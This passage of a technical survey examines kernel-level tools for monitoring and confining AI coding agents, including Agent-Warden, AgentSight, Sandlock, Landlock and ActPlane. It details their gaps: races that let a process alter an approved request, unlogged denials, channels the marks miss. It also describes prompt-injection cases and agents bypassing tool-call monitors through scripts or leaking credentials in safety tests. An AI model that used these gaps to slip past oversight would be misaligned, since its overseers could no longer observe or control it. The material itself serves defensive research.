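- When a marked child process exits, its parent receives the mark.

Suppose process A belongs to the agent and process B is an unrelated program on the same machine. A writes a file F, and B reads it later. Cui and colleagues represent the marks as a row of ones and zeros, here in the order A, F, B, which starts as (1, 0, 0). Each event *t* has a matrix C that contains a single 1, in the row of the source and the column of the destination. The marks *τ* then change by

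τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

where ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of times and plus, and ∨ keeps every mark that already exists. When A writes F, the row becomes (1, 1, 0). When B reads F, it becomes (1, 1, 1), and B now carries the agent's mark although the two processes have no common history. If B had read the file before A wrote to it, B would have stayed unmarked, because F had no mark to pass on. The order of events therefore matters, but the time between them doesn't. In practice, Agent-Warden never builds a matrix and simply updates one mark per event.

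In their test the chain was longer. A script started by the agent wrote a temporary file and renamed it. Agent-Warden attaches the mark to the inode, the kernel's record of the file, so the file kept its mark after the renaming. A monitoring script unrelated to the agent then started the program `cat`, which read the file and received the mark. When `cat` exited, the fourth rule passed the mark to the monitoring script. Cui and colleagues ran the test 30 times on each of two machines with each of two versions of Agent-Warden, and recovered the full chain in all 120 runs. The software therefore applies its rules reliably, at least in a scenario designed to fit them.

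The two versions differ in where they keep the marks. One uses an eBPF map keyed by process ID. The kernel reuses these IDs, so Agent-Warden has to delete each entry before its ID is reused, or a new process could inherit the mark of an unrelated one. The other version attaches the mark to the kernel's record of the process, and the kernel discards both together.

Cui and colleagues measured overhead with a program that started processes and wrote, read and renamed files 1,000 times in a row, and they repeated the measurement 90 times. The program ran 0.2% to 1.1% slower on a desktop-class AMD processor and 3.5% slower on a smaller ARM machine. The AMD slowdown was smaller than the variation between rounds, so the true figure could be close to zero. The test was stricter than AgentSight's in one respect, because an agent pauses to wait for its model, and monitoring during those pauses doesn't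 slow it down, whereas this program had no such pauses. But the test was synthetic, and Agent-Warden doesn't record network connections or model traffic.

### Marks that spread too far

The fourth rule deliberately over-approximates. A child process often returns its result to its parent through a pipe, which Agent-Warden does not follow, so the rule assumes that the parent used the result. Cui and colleagues accept some false connections so that Agent-Warden does not lose track of an agent that works through short-lived helper processes.

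But false connections can multiply, a problem researchers call dependency explosion. If a developer uses `cat` to look at a file that the agent wrote, the third rule marks `cat`, the fourth marks the developer's shell, and the first marks every program the developer starts from that shell for the rest of the day. The files those programs write are marked too. Cui and colleagues also mention that when a process has lost its original parent, the fourth rule may apply to systemd, the process that starts most services on many Linux machines. Taken literally, the rules would then mark every service that systemd starts afterwards. Agent-Warden's test didn't measure dependency explosion, which could make the marks useless within hours on a machine that people and agents share.

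The marks can also be incomplete. Besides pipes, Agent-Warden misses shared memory and files that a program maps into its memory instead of reading. It also loses a file's mark when the kernel removes the inode from memory to free space or the machine restarts. A monitor that has to reconstruct events from last week would need to store the marks on disk.

Even a correct mark shows only that something traces back to the agent. It doesn't identify which request led to it, which a reviewer would want to know in a session with fifty requests. Operating-system researchers used labels in systems such as Asbestos and HiStar long before language-model agents existed, but Bao and colleagues point out that a trace of this kind treats a whole agent session as one node. Their AgentLoupe combines labels with AgentSight's method of reading the model traffic. It gives each independent prompt a new number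 and carries that number across processes, files and network sockets.

The numbers also limit the spread. When a process that already carries an old number sends a new prompt to the model, AgentLoupe gives it a fresh number and records a reference to the old one. AgentLoupe doesn't let an older number or one from another session replace the current number, but it records the refused transfer. Bao and colleagues tested this on the cron attack and on a case where one session wrote a harmful instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe traced both back to the interaction that created the file.

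Bao and colleagues call the coverage complete and the association definitive, which goes further than their evidence. They write that they have not measured how often the labels are wrong or missing. They infer from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks, and leave a side-by-side run for future work. The cron example shows how a label could be wrong. Under their rules, a process receives a label as soon as it opens a labelled file, and its children inherit the label. Once cron has opened the agent's entry, it could pass the agent's label to other people's scheduled jobs, unless the user has set an expiry time or excluded such paths.

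### What AgentSight's 2026 releases changed

AgentSight has become easier to use since its publication, partly because it relies less on the kernel. In version 0.2.25, released in early 2026, the live view of running agents loaded eBPF probes and required root. By version 1.0.2, root was optional for that view, and Zheng and colleagues had changed the slogan from "Zero Instrumentation Required" to "Zero SDK Required". Without root, AgentSight takes snapshots of the running processes and reads the session files that agents such as Claude Code and Codex save on disk. In version 1.0.29, these files also let it work on Windows and macOS, where it has no eBPF probes. The `record` command, which captures a whole session with probes, still needs root on Linux.

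Session files are often good enough for finding out why a run failed or what it cost, but for oversight they are less reliable than kernel data because the agent's own software writes them. The release notes themselves list logs that can be "incomplete, disabled, or modified" as a weakness of application-level tools. Overseers using AgentSight's live view therefore need to know whether the data came from the kernel or from the agent.

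The releases also weaken the claim that both boundaries are equally stable. Claude Code and programs built on Node.js include their own copy of the encryption library, so AgentSight has to locate the right functions inside each program. Zheng and colleagues have given up on using eBPF for the code editor Cursor, because its encryption code is hard to find and its messages use a different format. System calls are the same for every program on the machine, but access to the model's text, which explains those calls, depends on how each vendor builds and packages its agent and is therefore more likely to break with an update.

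It is less clear how much of the published analysis the tool includes. eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight Collector*, the guide to the component that processes events in version 0.2.6, lists analysers that reassemble replies, parse and filter traffic, and write log files, but not the three-signal linking or the second model. A companion library does match processes to sessions, according to AgentSight's *agent-session 0.5.8*. The code of *agent-session 0.3.3* lists several kinds of evidence for a match, including open files and a recently used directory, and allows start times to differ by up to 30 seconds. Matching a process to a session is coarser than matching an event to one reply within half a second. AgentSight as installed today may therefore not do everything it did in the 2025 case studies.

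### When the judgement comes too late

In the prompt-injection test, the account list had already left the machine when the second model flagged the attack. The harm from such a delay depends on the action. A developer can revert a bad edit in a version-controlled repository, and can replace a leaked key if the warning comes before someone uses it. But nobody can take back a customer database once it has reached a stranger's server. The case for recording is therefore strongest for agents that work on copies and hold few secrets, and much weaker for an agent with access to production data.

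*AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, also joins the two layers, but does so before the action. It assesses a tool call against the agent's identity, the origin of its inputs and the tool's declared behaviour, then uses the result to produce a list of permitted system calls, which the kernel enforces from the moment the tool starts. This removes the delay but requires predicting what a legitimate tool will do, which the advocates of recording wanted to avoid.

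Labels make it possible to act earlier without a full prediction, because a label is already in the kernel when the next operation begins, while a second model needs time to read a trace. Cui and colleagues suggest that a future Agent-Warden could use LSM hooks or seccomp to refuse an operation based on its labels, for example when a process that has read a secret tries to open an outside connection. Over-approximation would then do more harm, because a false label could block a developer who only looked at a file, instead of just wasting a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

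## The case for suspending a call while a supervisor decides

AgentSight's second model recognised the prompt injection only after the account list had left the machine. A supervisor that suspends system calls can prevent that kind of loss because it examines each call before the kernel runs it. The supervisor is a user-space program, so it can also use information that the kernel lacks. Wang and Zheng, who built Sandlock around this idea, point out that the software running an agent usually has information about which tool the agent is calling, what the previous step did, and whether there is any reason for the current step to start a program.

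Critics object that switching to another process for every decision is slow, and that a program may be able to change its request after the supervisor approves it.

### What a filter receives

Suppose a Python test calls `connect` to reach a web server. On a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine, a seccomp filter receives the number 42, which identifies `connect`, and the call's three arguments, which might be 5, 140731002155008 and 16. The 5 is a socket's descriptor, the long number is a pointer to the network address in the test's memory, and the 16 is the address's length in bytes. The filter can't follow the pointer, so it can't tell whether the test is connecting to the company's git server or a stranger's machine.

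Filters also can't store anything from one call to the next. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a container manager that needs `execve` once, to start the container's main program. Its filter can't count calls, so it has to allow `execve` for as long as the container runs. A process can add filters but never remove one, so any call the last phase of a job needs must stay allowed in all the earlier phases.

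### How the kernel hands over the decision

Seccomp user notification passes such decisions to another process. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the exchange between a target, whose calls the kernel suspends, and a supervisor. For the `connect` call above, it goes as follows:

1. The target installs a filter with a flag that requests notifications, and the kernel returns a special descriptor, the listener. In an agent system, the target is usually the child process that the harness has just forked to run a command.
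2. The target passes the listener to the supervisor, for example over a local socket. Sandlock's child process then waits until the supervisor is ready before it starts any program.
3. The test calls `connect`. The filter returns the action "notify", and the kernel puts the calling thread to sleep without executing the call.
4. The supervisor reads a notification from the listener. It contains everything the filter received, the thread's ID and a unique number, the cookie, that identifies the request. The supervisor then opens the file in `/proc` that represents the thread's memory and reads the network address from the place the pointer gives.
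5. The supervisor asks the kernel whether the cookie is still valid, meaning that the thread is still waiting on this call.
6. The supervisor sends a reply with the cookie. It can make the call return an error, make it return a success value without running, or tell the kernel to execute it normally. The thread then wakes up.

The validity check is necessary because a request can go stale while the supervisor is reading the target's memory. The target may exit and a new process may receive its thread ID, so the supervisor would read the wrong program's memory. A signal may also interrupt the call. The target could then reuse the memory for something else, and the supervisor would read whatever is there as a network address. Linux man-pages require a check after each read from the target's memory and before any use of the result.

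Signals can also add duplicate entries to a supervisor's log. If the target's signal handler is set to restart interrupted calls, the kernel restarts the call and sends a second notification for it. A supervisor that limits how often an agent may do something has to allow for these repeats.

A thread can have only one filter with a listener, according to the Linux *seccomp(2)* man page. If a container manager already supervises the agent's processes through a listener, the harness can't add its own supervisor for them.

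If the supervisor exits, any later call that the filter refers to it fails with ENOSYS, "function not implemented". These calls don't get through unchecked, but the agent can't do any work that depends on them. Programs normally receive this error from a kernel that lacks the call, and some respond by trying an older call with the same effect, so the filter should cover the older calls too. The Linux man-pages don't describe what happens to a call that is already waiting when the supervisor exits. If the supervisor hangs instead, the call stays suspended until a reply or a signal arrives. The protocol has no time limit, so whoever deploys the supervisor needs a way to detect that it has stopped answering.

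### When the request changes after the check

The Linux man-pages state that notification "must not be used to make security policy decisions" because of the check-to-use race. Suppose the supervisor has read the address, approved it and told the kernel to execute the call. The kernel then reads the address from the target's memory again, but another thread of the target, or a process that shares its memory, may have replaced it since the supervisor read it. The kernel would then connect to a destination the supervisor didn't approve. Checking the cookie doesn't help, because the same thread is still waiting on the same call.

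The race affects calls that the supervisor allows to continue, mainly through arguments that the target passes by pointer. It doesn't affect refused calls, since they never run. The kernel's developers intended notification for a different job, letting a privileged container manager do things that a container can't do itself, such as mounting a disk. The manager can safely let a call continue if the kernel or another security mechanism would block a dangerous version of it anyway. The same applies to an agent's supervisor. It can tighten a boundary that something else enforces, but if it is the only boundary, it can't safely let calls continue.

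The supervisor can fix this by performing the operation itself. When a confined program calls `connect`, Sandlock's supervisor copies the program's socket descriptor into its own process, so that both descriptors refer to the same socket. It reads the address once, checks that the request is still valid, and compares its private copy of the address with the approved list. If the address is on the list, the supervisor calls `connect` with that copy and reports success. The program's socket is now connected, and because the kernel never reads the program's version of the address, changing that version after the check has no effect.

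Similarly, since Linux 5.9, a supervisor has been able to open a file and add the descriptor to the target's table. Since Linux 5.14, it has been able to add the descriptor and reply in one step, which prevents a target that has already abandoned the call from being left with a stray descriptor.

When the supervisor performs an operation for the target, however, the kernel applies the supervisor's permissions, not the restrictions that the target placed on itself. If the supervisor misreads an address or compares it with the wrong list, there may be nothing else to stop the connection. Wang and Zheng include the supervisor, the kernel and the program that launches the agent among the components that users have to trust.

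A supervisor can't perform `execve` for another process, because the call replaces the program of whichever process makes it. Sandlock therefore has to let the original call continue. Before reading the arguments, it uses the kernel's debugging interface to stop every thread and process that might share the caller's memory. It also intercepts the creation of new processes so that it doesn't miss any. If the machine's settings forbid this use of the debugging interface, Sandlock refuses the call. Wang and Zheng chose this over a check that an attacker could defeat, but it means that a developer on such a machine can't use this feature.

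### Fixed rules in Landlock

Most limits on an agent don't depend on what happens during the session. A coding agent may write to its project directory but may not read the user's SSH keys, whatever the task. Sandlock enforces these limits with Landlock, a Linux security module that lets a process restrict itself without special privileges.

Landlock has been part of Linux since version 5.13. Salaün's *Landlock* (2026) explains that a program first creates a ruleset, which lists the kinds of action it governs, such as reading files or opening TCP connections. Landlock denies every governed action unless a rule allows it. One rule might allow reading and executing files under `/usr`, and another might allow writing under the project directory. The program then applies the ruleset to itself, and the kernel enforces it on the program and on every process it creates from then on. None of these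 processes can remove the ruleset, but they can add up to 15 more, and an action has to pass them all.

Landlock checks file access at LSM hooks, after the kernel has copied the path and found the file. A program that then rewrites the path in its own memory can't change which file the kernel uses, so the check-to-use race doesn't arise.

Landlock originally covered only files. Version 4 of its interface added TCP ports, version 10 added UDP ports, and version 12, which appears in the October 2026 documentation, added Linux capabilities and namespaces. Landlock can now deny the use of capabilities that a process gains by creating a user namespace, which `no_new_privs` does not do. The process's capability sets still list them, so a monitor that reads only the sets will overestimate what the process can do.

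Landlock also has limits that matter for agents:

- Network rules name ports and not hosts. A rule that allows port 443 allows a connection to nearly any web server in the world.
- File rules don't apply to files that the process opened before it restricted itself, so a launcher should close any descriptor that it doesn't mean to share.
- Landlock can't yet restrict some file operations, including `chmod` and `chown`, which change a file's permissions and owner.

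Landlock's default logging is also poorly suited to oversight. By default, the kernel writes a denial to the audit log only if the program that applied the ruleset caused it. In an agent system, a child of the harness applies the ruleset and then calls `execve` to become a shell. Denials after that point aren't logged unless the launcher has set a flag, so an overseer could find an empty log even if the agent repeatedly tried to read a forbidden file. Landlock's tracepoints report denials regardless of these settings, so an eBPF monitor attached to them would still record the attempts.

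### Which rules go where in Sandlock

Wang and Zheng assign each rule to the earliest point where a reliable decision is possible. If a decision can't be made without a race, Sandlock refuses the operation. The table shows these assignments.

| Question | Decided by | Method |
|---|---|---|
| May the program read or write in this directory? | Landlock | A rule set before the program starts |
| May it connect to this TCP port on any host? | Landlock | A rule set before the program starts |
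| May it ever make this system call? | Seccomp filter | The filter denies the call by its number |
| May it connect to this host? | Supervisor | The supervisor connects on its behalf |
| May it send this web request? | Supervisor and a local proxy | The proxy reads the method, host and path |
| May it start a program with these arguments? | Supervisor | The supervisor stops processes that share memory, then lets the call continue |

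All of this works under an ordinary user account, unlike enforcement through eBPF programs at LSM hooks. Sandlock does need Linux 6.12 or later and will not run on a kernel whose Landlock version is too old.

The supervisor can also redirect a program's file writes to a separate directory. When the program exits, the user can merge, inspect or discard the changes. This gives a reviewer some time that recording alone doesn't, but only for files. Sandlock can't take back anything sent over the network, so its network rules have to apply before anything is sent.

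### Revoking network access before the tests

In Wang and Zheng's `npm install` example, a JavaScript project should lose network access after installation and before testing. To enforce this, the developer gives Sandlock a callback, a short function that Sandlock runs while a call is suspended. The callback receives the call's name, the process's ID and, for `execve`, the arguments.

During the installation, npm tries to connect to the registry, and the supervisor finds the address on the list of permitted destinations and makes the connection. After npm exits, the shell calls `execve` to start the test runner. The kernel suspends the call and the callback runs. The callback recognises the test runner, empties the list and lets `execve` continue. If a library in the tests then tries to contact an outside server, the supervisor refuses. The list is empty before the test runner's first instruction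 runs, so the tests never have network access.

Much depends on how the callback recognises the change. Wang and Zheng's sample callback is crude. It revokes network access whenever a program starts, unless the arguments mention the download tool curl, in which case it only flags the event. In a real installation, this would cut off npm as soon as it started a helper program. A more careful callback would look for the test runner by name, but a hostile program can run under any name, and Wang and Zheng treat the arguments only as a signal, not as a boundary.

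Revocation also comes too late for code that runs during the installation. Packages can include scripts that npm runs while the registry is still reachable, and only the list of hosts restricts those scripts. A process left over from the installation may also hold an open connection, so the harness should end such processes before the tests begin. If the harness can run the installation and the tests as separate commands, it can give each command its own rules from the start and doesn't have to detect when one ends and the other begins. The callback is most useful when one command does both, as in `npm install && npm test`.

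Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of whether Sandlock enforces its rules, and all ten came out as expected. For instance, a program couldn't read outside its permitted directories or connect to an unlisted host. None of the checks revoked access during a run or tried to exploit the race, so the evidence that Sandlock handles those two cases comes only from its design.

### What the delay costs

Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of a program. Running `echo`, a command that only prints text, took about 6 milliseconds in total under Sandlock and roughly 44 times as long under the container system Docker on the same machine. The difference matters for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute.

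Wang and Zheng also tested the database Redis. It handled 75,200 write requests per second inside Sandlock and 75,500 outside, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. But this test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so the kernel decided nearly everything and the supervisor had little to do. In another test, two confined programs exchanged short messages and the supervisor handled every send. The median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds.

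Jia and colleagues had already measured the worst case for notification. They timed `getppid`, which only returns a process's parent ID, so nearly all the measured time was spent on checking. The call took 332 processor cycles with an eBPF filter and 15,045 with a supervisor, about 45 times as many. They then ran six server programs with every system call sent to a supervisor, which raised average latency by between 48% and 188% and reduced throughput by between 32% and 65%.

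They also tried a hybrid, in which an ordinary filter decided the easy cases and referred only the rest to the supervisor. The extra latency was between 5% and 108%. For Redis, the hybrid was about as fast as filters alone because few calls reached the supervisor, which agrees with Sandlock's Redis result. Each notification is slow, but a design that refers few calls can avoid most of the delay.

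The objection about speed is also weaker for agents than for servers. On the 3.6 GHz processor that Jia and colleagues used, 15,045 cycles take about 4 microseconds. A build that referred 100,000 calls to a supervisor would therefore take roughly 0.4 seconds longer, which is less time than many language model replies take. Sandlock's callback takes longer than a bare notification because Sandlock also has to track new processes. Turning the callback off raised the rate at which Sandlock could create processes by about 30%. Still, the delay would become a serious problem only if the supervisor had to consult a language model or a person about many of the calls.

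### An alternative inside the kernel

Jia and colleagues wanted to remove the supervisor from most decisions by allowing seccomp filters to use eBPF. Their filters can keep data in maps, so they can count calls or remember which phase a program is in. They can also read memory through pointers. To prevent the race, the kernel either copies the argument to memory that the program can't reach or stops the program from changing the original. An unprivileged process can install such a filter on itself, as with ordinary seccomp filters.

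They implemented this in a modified version of Linux 5.15 and tested it on the same six servers. A filter that tracked whether a server was still starting up could block the calls needed only afterwards, which reduced the number of calls available during start-up by 34% to 55% compared with ordinary filters. The same idea would suit the JavaScript project, since a filter could record that the tests had begun and refuse `connect` from then on. It would have no information about which tool the agent was calling or why unless a privileged process wrote that into one of its maps.

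Kernel developers were sceptical. When an earlier version of the idea came up in 2018, the seccomp maintainer Kees Cook replied that seccomp shouldn't need eBPF and that he wanted an "overwhelmingly good reason" to add it. Others worried about giving unprivileged programs access to a complicated part of the kernel, where a bug in the verifier could let a malicious filter do damage. Jia and colleagues answered the first objection with their examples. They accepted that the second was a real risk and added a setting that restricts the new filters to administrators, though this would remove much of the benefit for an agent running under a developer's own account.

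Mainline Linux does not appear to have adopted the proposal. According to the Linux man-pages, a seccomp filter still can't read the data that a pointer argument points to. Sandlock, which Wang and Zheng tested on Linux 6.18 in 2026, relies on ordinary filters and notification. This evidence is indirect, and a newer kernel could differ, but developers who need to allow or deny calls based on a path or an address should plan without eBPF filters in seccomp.

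### Doing without run-time decisions

Nono, an open-source sandbox for agents, takes a simpler approach. Help Net Security's *Nono* describes how the sandbox uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt, a similar mechanism, on macOS to restrict an agent for the life of its process. A newer feature gives each tool call its own permissions, which expire when the call finishes. An agent could then install packages in one call with network access and run the tests in another without it, and no supervisor would have to detect when installation ends and testing begins. If the agent puts both steps into a single command, they share one set of permissions.

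Nono also keeps real credentials away from the agent. A tool receives a stand-in, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real credential only in requests to an approved service. If the agent leaks the stand-in, it will not work elsewhere, but the agent can still misuse the approved service through the proxy. Luke Hinds, one of Nono's developers, explained this design to Help Net Security. The article includes praise from a Datadog engineer but no measurements of speed or resistance to attack.

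Fixed permissions require no supervisor that could crash, misread an address or lose a race. But someone has to specify in advance which permissions each tool needs, and a coding agent's most important tool is a shell, which may need almost any of them.

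## The case for rules written by agents and enforced in the kernel

A person who sets an agent's permissions in advance often doesn't know which test command a project uses or where its generated files belong. The agent usually learns this within minutes by reading the repository. The policy engine ActPlane therefore lets the agent write the rules, and eBPF programs in the kernel enforce them on the agent's whole process tree. The open-source project eunomia-bpf, which also hosts AgentSight, published ActPlane in June 2026.

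ActPlane's developers argue that neither the agent nor the kernel could both write the rules and enforce them. "Run the tests before committing" means `go test` in one project and `pytest` in another, and the kernel cannot determine which. But a check on the agent's tool calls misses what happens below them in the operating system. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes the same limit in Prempti, a Falco project tool that applies policies to coding agents' tool calls.

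The developers also object that sandboxes refuse an action with a bare "not permitted", which gives the agent no hint of which instruction it broke or what it should do instead.

### What projects ask of their agents

To find out which rules projects need, ActPlane's developers examined 2,116 statements in 64 code repositories. They concluded that, for 83% of the policies they found, system events could show whether an agent complied. Of those policies, 73.6% depend on the project or the current task, so an administrator couldn't write them once and apply them everywhere.

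ActPlane handles only some of what the system can observe. It covers the 607 policies, 45% of the dataset, that concern a single event or how several events relate. Other policies concern what a file contains, such as its coding style. The kernel can report that a process wrote the file, but a linter, which checks source code, is better suited to evaluating the contents.

Most of the 607 policies are about good working habits. When a model translated them into ActPlane rules, 60% of the rule clauses covered starting programs, 37% writing files, and under 1% the network. The study therefore supports the claim that rules need context, but it provides little evidence about privilege escalation or undeclared connections.

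### "Run tests before committing", event by event

An ActPlane rule names an operation, the processes it applies to, any exceptions, and an effect, and can include an explanation for the agent. For example, one rule from a project written in Go kills `git commit` if the process is labeled AGENT, unless `go test` has succeeded (exit status 0) since the last write to a Go file.

| Event | What changes in ActPlane's record | Could the agent commit now? |
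|---|---|---|
| The agent program `claude` starts | The process receives the label AGENT, which its descendants will inherit | No |
| The agent edits `login.go` | A Go file has changed | No |
| `go test` exits with status 1 | Nothing, because the rule requires status 0 | No |
| The agent corrects the file, and `go test` exits with status 0 | The exception now applies | Yes |
| A formatting tool rewrites `login.go` | The write makes the test result out of date | No |
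| A script, `release.sh`, starts `git commit` | The new process carries AGENT and no exception applies, so ActPlane kills it | No |
| `go test` passes again | The exception applies again | Yes |

In the sixth event, a tool-call monitor would have received only `./release.sh`. ActPlane reaches the right decision because the label passed from the agent to the script and then to git.

Labels also pass through files, as in Agent-Warden, and through network connections. For example, one rule can label any process that reads `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and another can block processes with that label from connecting to an outside address. ActPlane stores an object's labels as 64 bits and merges two sets with a single "or" operation, so it doesn't have to search a log of past events for each decision.

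After a match, a user-space program combines the kernel's report and the rule's explanation into a message and writes it to a file. A hook in the harness then passes the model this message, which in this case includes an instruction to run `go test ./...` before committing. Without such a hook, the agent sees only that git terminated unexpectedly.

The rule in this example also covers less than the instruction behind it. The message specifies `go test ./...`, which tests every package in the project, but the rule accepts any successful `go test`, including a run on one small package. ActPlane's language can match only one argument of a command, so it can't require both `test` and `./...`. The rule also looks for the program git, so it wouldn't apply to a development tool that makes commits through a software library without starting git. To cover such cases, a rule has to describe the effect,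 a change to the repository's history, instead of one command that produces it.

### Why "block" comes before the effect and "kill" after it

ActPlane offers three effects. "Notify" lets the operation proceed and sends the agent a message. "Block" makes an LSM hook refuse the operation before it happens, but the process continues and can try something else. "Kill" terminates the process from a tracepoint that the kernel reaches only after the operation has taken place. Similarly, Tetragon's kill signal does not always stop the operation that triggered it.

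The delay matters more for some operations than for others. The testing rule is triggered when git starts, and the signal should arrive before git can create the commit. If a rule is triggered by a file write, the data may already be in the file when the process dies.

The developers suggest "block" for an agent that writes to the wrong directory by mistake, and "kill" for a compromised agent that would otherwise look for another way. But a compromised agent may also attempt something irreversible, and then refusing the operation has to come first. Rules for irreversible operations should therefore use "block", even if the person writing them would also like to end the process.

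In the 607 translated policies, 66% of the clauses only notify, 29% block and 5% kill, so most clauses guide the agent but don't prevent anything by themselves.

### Policy domains

If an agent could delete rules as easily as it adds them, a malicious instruction on a web page could tell it to delete the inconvenient ones first. ActPlane therefore assigns every process tree to a policy domain. A new domain D inherits everything from its parent:

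policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)

An agent can add local rules but cannot remove, disable or weaken the rules it inherited. Suppose a company loads a rule that blocks outside connections by any process that has read `.env`. A coding agent starts in a domain below the company's. It creates a sub-agent to update the documentation and adds a rule that blocks the sub-agent from writing outside `docs/`. The sub-agent is subject to both rules and cannot remove either. Another agent on the same machine, in a separate domain, is subject only to the company's rule.

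The agent doesn't need the privileges required to load eBPF programs. It writes a compiled change to a ring buffer, which here carries data from user space into the kernel, and a checker in the kernel accepts or rejects the change. Each domain has a record with one bit for each rule and label it inherited, and the checker rejects any change that would clear one of these bits.

Some additions also weaken a rule. If an inherited rule has an exception, an agent might add a label that qualifies its own process for the exception, so the checker rejects such labels too.

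This asymmetry limits the damage from a bad rule. An agent that adds a foolish restriction obstructs its own work and that of its sub-agents, but it doesn't expose anything that was protected before. However, an agent can also withdraw rules it wrote, so the coding agent can lift the `docs/` restriction. Self-imposed rules can therefore catch an agent's mistakes, but they offer little protection once someone else controls it. Only inherited rules, written by someone above the agent, still hold then.

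The developers write that agents can't yet add ordering conditions while running, so a rule like the one about tests has to be in place when the agent starts. They also write that labels accumulate in long sessions until they restrict too much, and that starting a fresh subprocess clears inherited labels, but they don't specify who may do this. If the agent could, it could remove the label that the company's `.env` rule depends on, so only the author of a rule should be able to clear the labels it uses.

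### The test with 190 sessions

The ActPlane evaluation used 38 of the 607 policies, from 15 repositories. For each policy, a model wrote five short coding sessions without seeing the rules or the monitors. Two complied with the policy, although one of these looked like a violation. The other three broke it, either directly through a tool call, through a script, or through a harmless-looking file that hid the forbidden step. A second model translated each policy into rules without seeing the sessions. The evaluation then replayed the 190 sessions and let the agent continue for up to five more steps to test how it reacted.

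The evaluation compared ActPlane with three methods that work on tool calls: a language model that approves or rejects each call, fixed text patterns, and FIDES, which tracks the flow of data between tools. It also tested ActPlane without its explanations.

| Method | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Compliant sessions left alone, of 76 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that checks each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
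| Text patterns | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

A monitor that did nothing would have scored 40% by leaving all 76 compliant sessions alone, so the tool-call methods did only slightly better than no monitor. They did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the indirect ones, which made up two thirds of the violations by design. A test with a larger share of direct violations would have produced a smaller gap, and it isn't known how often agents break rules indirectly in practice.

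ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 compliant sessions. The developers attribute 17 of these errors to rules the translating model had made too broad. Rules that were too narrow caused it to miss violations. When the developers showed the model the 28 violations ActPlane had failed to handle and let it revise the rules once, ActPlane handled 26. But the model had seen those cases, and the developers don't report rerunning the compliant sessions, where broader rules might have caused more false alarms.

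### How much an explanation helps

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations with explanations and 75.4% without them. The agent complied in 97.7% of the detected cases with explanations, but in only 31.4% without them. These figures suggest that the ordinary error Haesbaert prefers to a kill signal often isn't enough for an agent, and that an explanation could turn many refusals into corrected behaviour.

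The scoring may exaggerate the difference. A language model judged the outcomes and was told to count a violation as correctly handled if the agent learned of it and might try to comply. The agent didn't have to finish the task, and a warning counted even if the forbidden operation had already happened. The 97.7% is therefore closer to the share of cases in which the feedback reached the agent than to the share in which the agent corrected the violation. The overall score of 75.8% also doesn't measure how many violations ActPlane prevented.

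The same instructions put the version without explanations at a disadvantage. A "notify" rule has no visible effect if no message reaches the agent, and the judge had to count that as a miss. This may also explain why that version had only one false alarm, since an unnecessary warning can't count as a false alarm if the agent never receives it.

The judge seems to have followed its instructions well. The developers reviewed 50 random judgements, plus those the judge had flagged as doubtful, and agreed with all of them. Fifty correct judgements in a row would be unlikely if the error rate were above about 6%, and an error rate that low can't explain ActPlane's lead of at least 22 points over the other systems. With a different model as both agent and judge, ActPlane scored 77.4% and the ranking stayed the same. The more serious doubt is about what the judge was told to count as success.

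### Tests on complete tasks

The 190 sessions test single decisions. To test ActPlane on complete programming tasks, the developers used OctoBench, a benchmark that scores how well coding agents follow instructions from users and project files. They selected the 21 of its 217 tasks that had suitable rules. A separate agent wrote the initial rules and refined them during the work, submitting 110 changes in total. Compared with no enforcement, scores rose by 9.9 points on the user's requests and by 9.7 points on implementation and testing, but by only 2.8 points on compliance checks. The compliance gain is surprisingly small for a tool meant to improve compliance, and 21 tasks are too few to show whether it differs from zero.

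The safety test used OpenAgentSafety, a larger set of 361 workplace tasks that an agent can complete only by doing something unsafe, such as leaking credentials or altering financial records. A model read each task description and wrote rules before the agent started, and the developers loaded the rules in a higher domain, where the agent couldn't weaken them. Without enforcement, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks where the agent had behaved safely without it.

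The rules couldn't catch the remaining 28 cases. In some, the harm was a chat message or the text of a file. In others, the model had written a rule for the right action, but the agent achieved the same effect inside another service, for example by uploading a file over a web protocol or changing a database. ActPlane's hooks don't cover those routes. The developers propose hooks that parse the protocols of such services, which would require separate work for each protocol.

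The test also made writing the rules much easier, because the task description asked for the unsafe action and often named the file or command. In a prompt injection, the user's request is harmless and the malicious instruction appears later. A model given only the request can still forbid access to obvious secrets, but it has no information about what the attacker will ask for. The 74% applies to harmful requests made openly, and it would probably be lower for injected ones.

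In all of these tests, the rules came mainly from a model other than the agent under test. A separate model translated the 38 policies, another wrote the safety rules, and in OctoBench a policy agent wrote rules for a sub-agent. The results support the claim that models can write useful rules quickly and cheaply, at about 3 cents per policy. They don't show that an agent will write good rules for itself, which is harder if it has already misunderstood its task.

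### What the rules cost

With 32 rules, ActPlane slowed a replay of recorded agent actions by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. No rule matched anything during these runs.

ActPlane mainly slows down opening files. One `open` call took 0.58 microseconds without ActPlane, 6.92 with 32 rules and 13.40 with 100, because ActPlane looks up the path and goes through the rules each time. The delay will hardly matter for an agent that waits several seconds for each model reply, but it will for a program that does little except open files. In *ContractWarden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured slowdowns on workloads of that kind of 33% to 61% in a virtual machine and 137% to 179% on a physical one.

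### Checking a rule before it runs

ActPlane's compiler rejects rules with faulty syntax, but a model can usually write rules that pass. All 607 policies compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. But a rule that compiles may still require something the kernel can't do. Galletta's BPFence, published in September 2026, addresses this problem with a type system, which is a set of checks that the compiler applies to a rule before anyone loads it.

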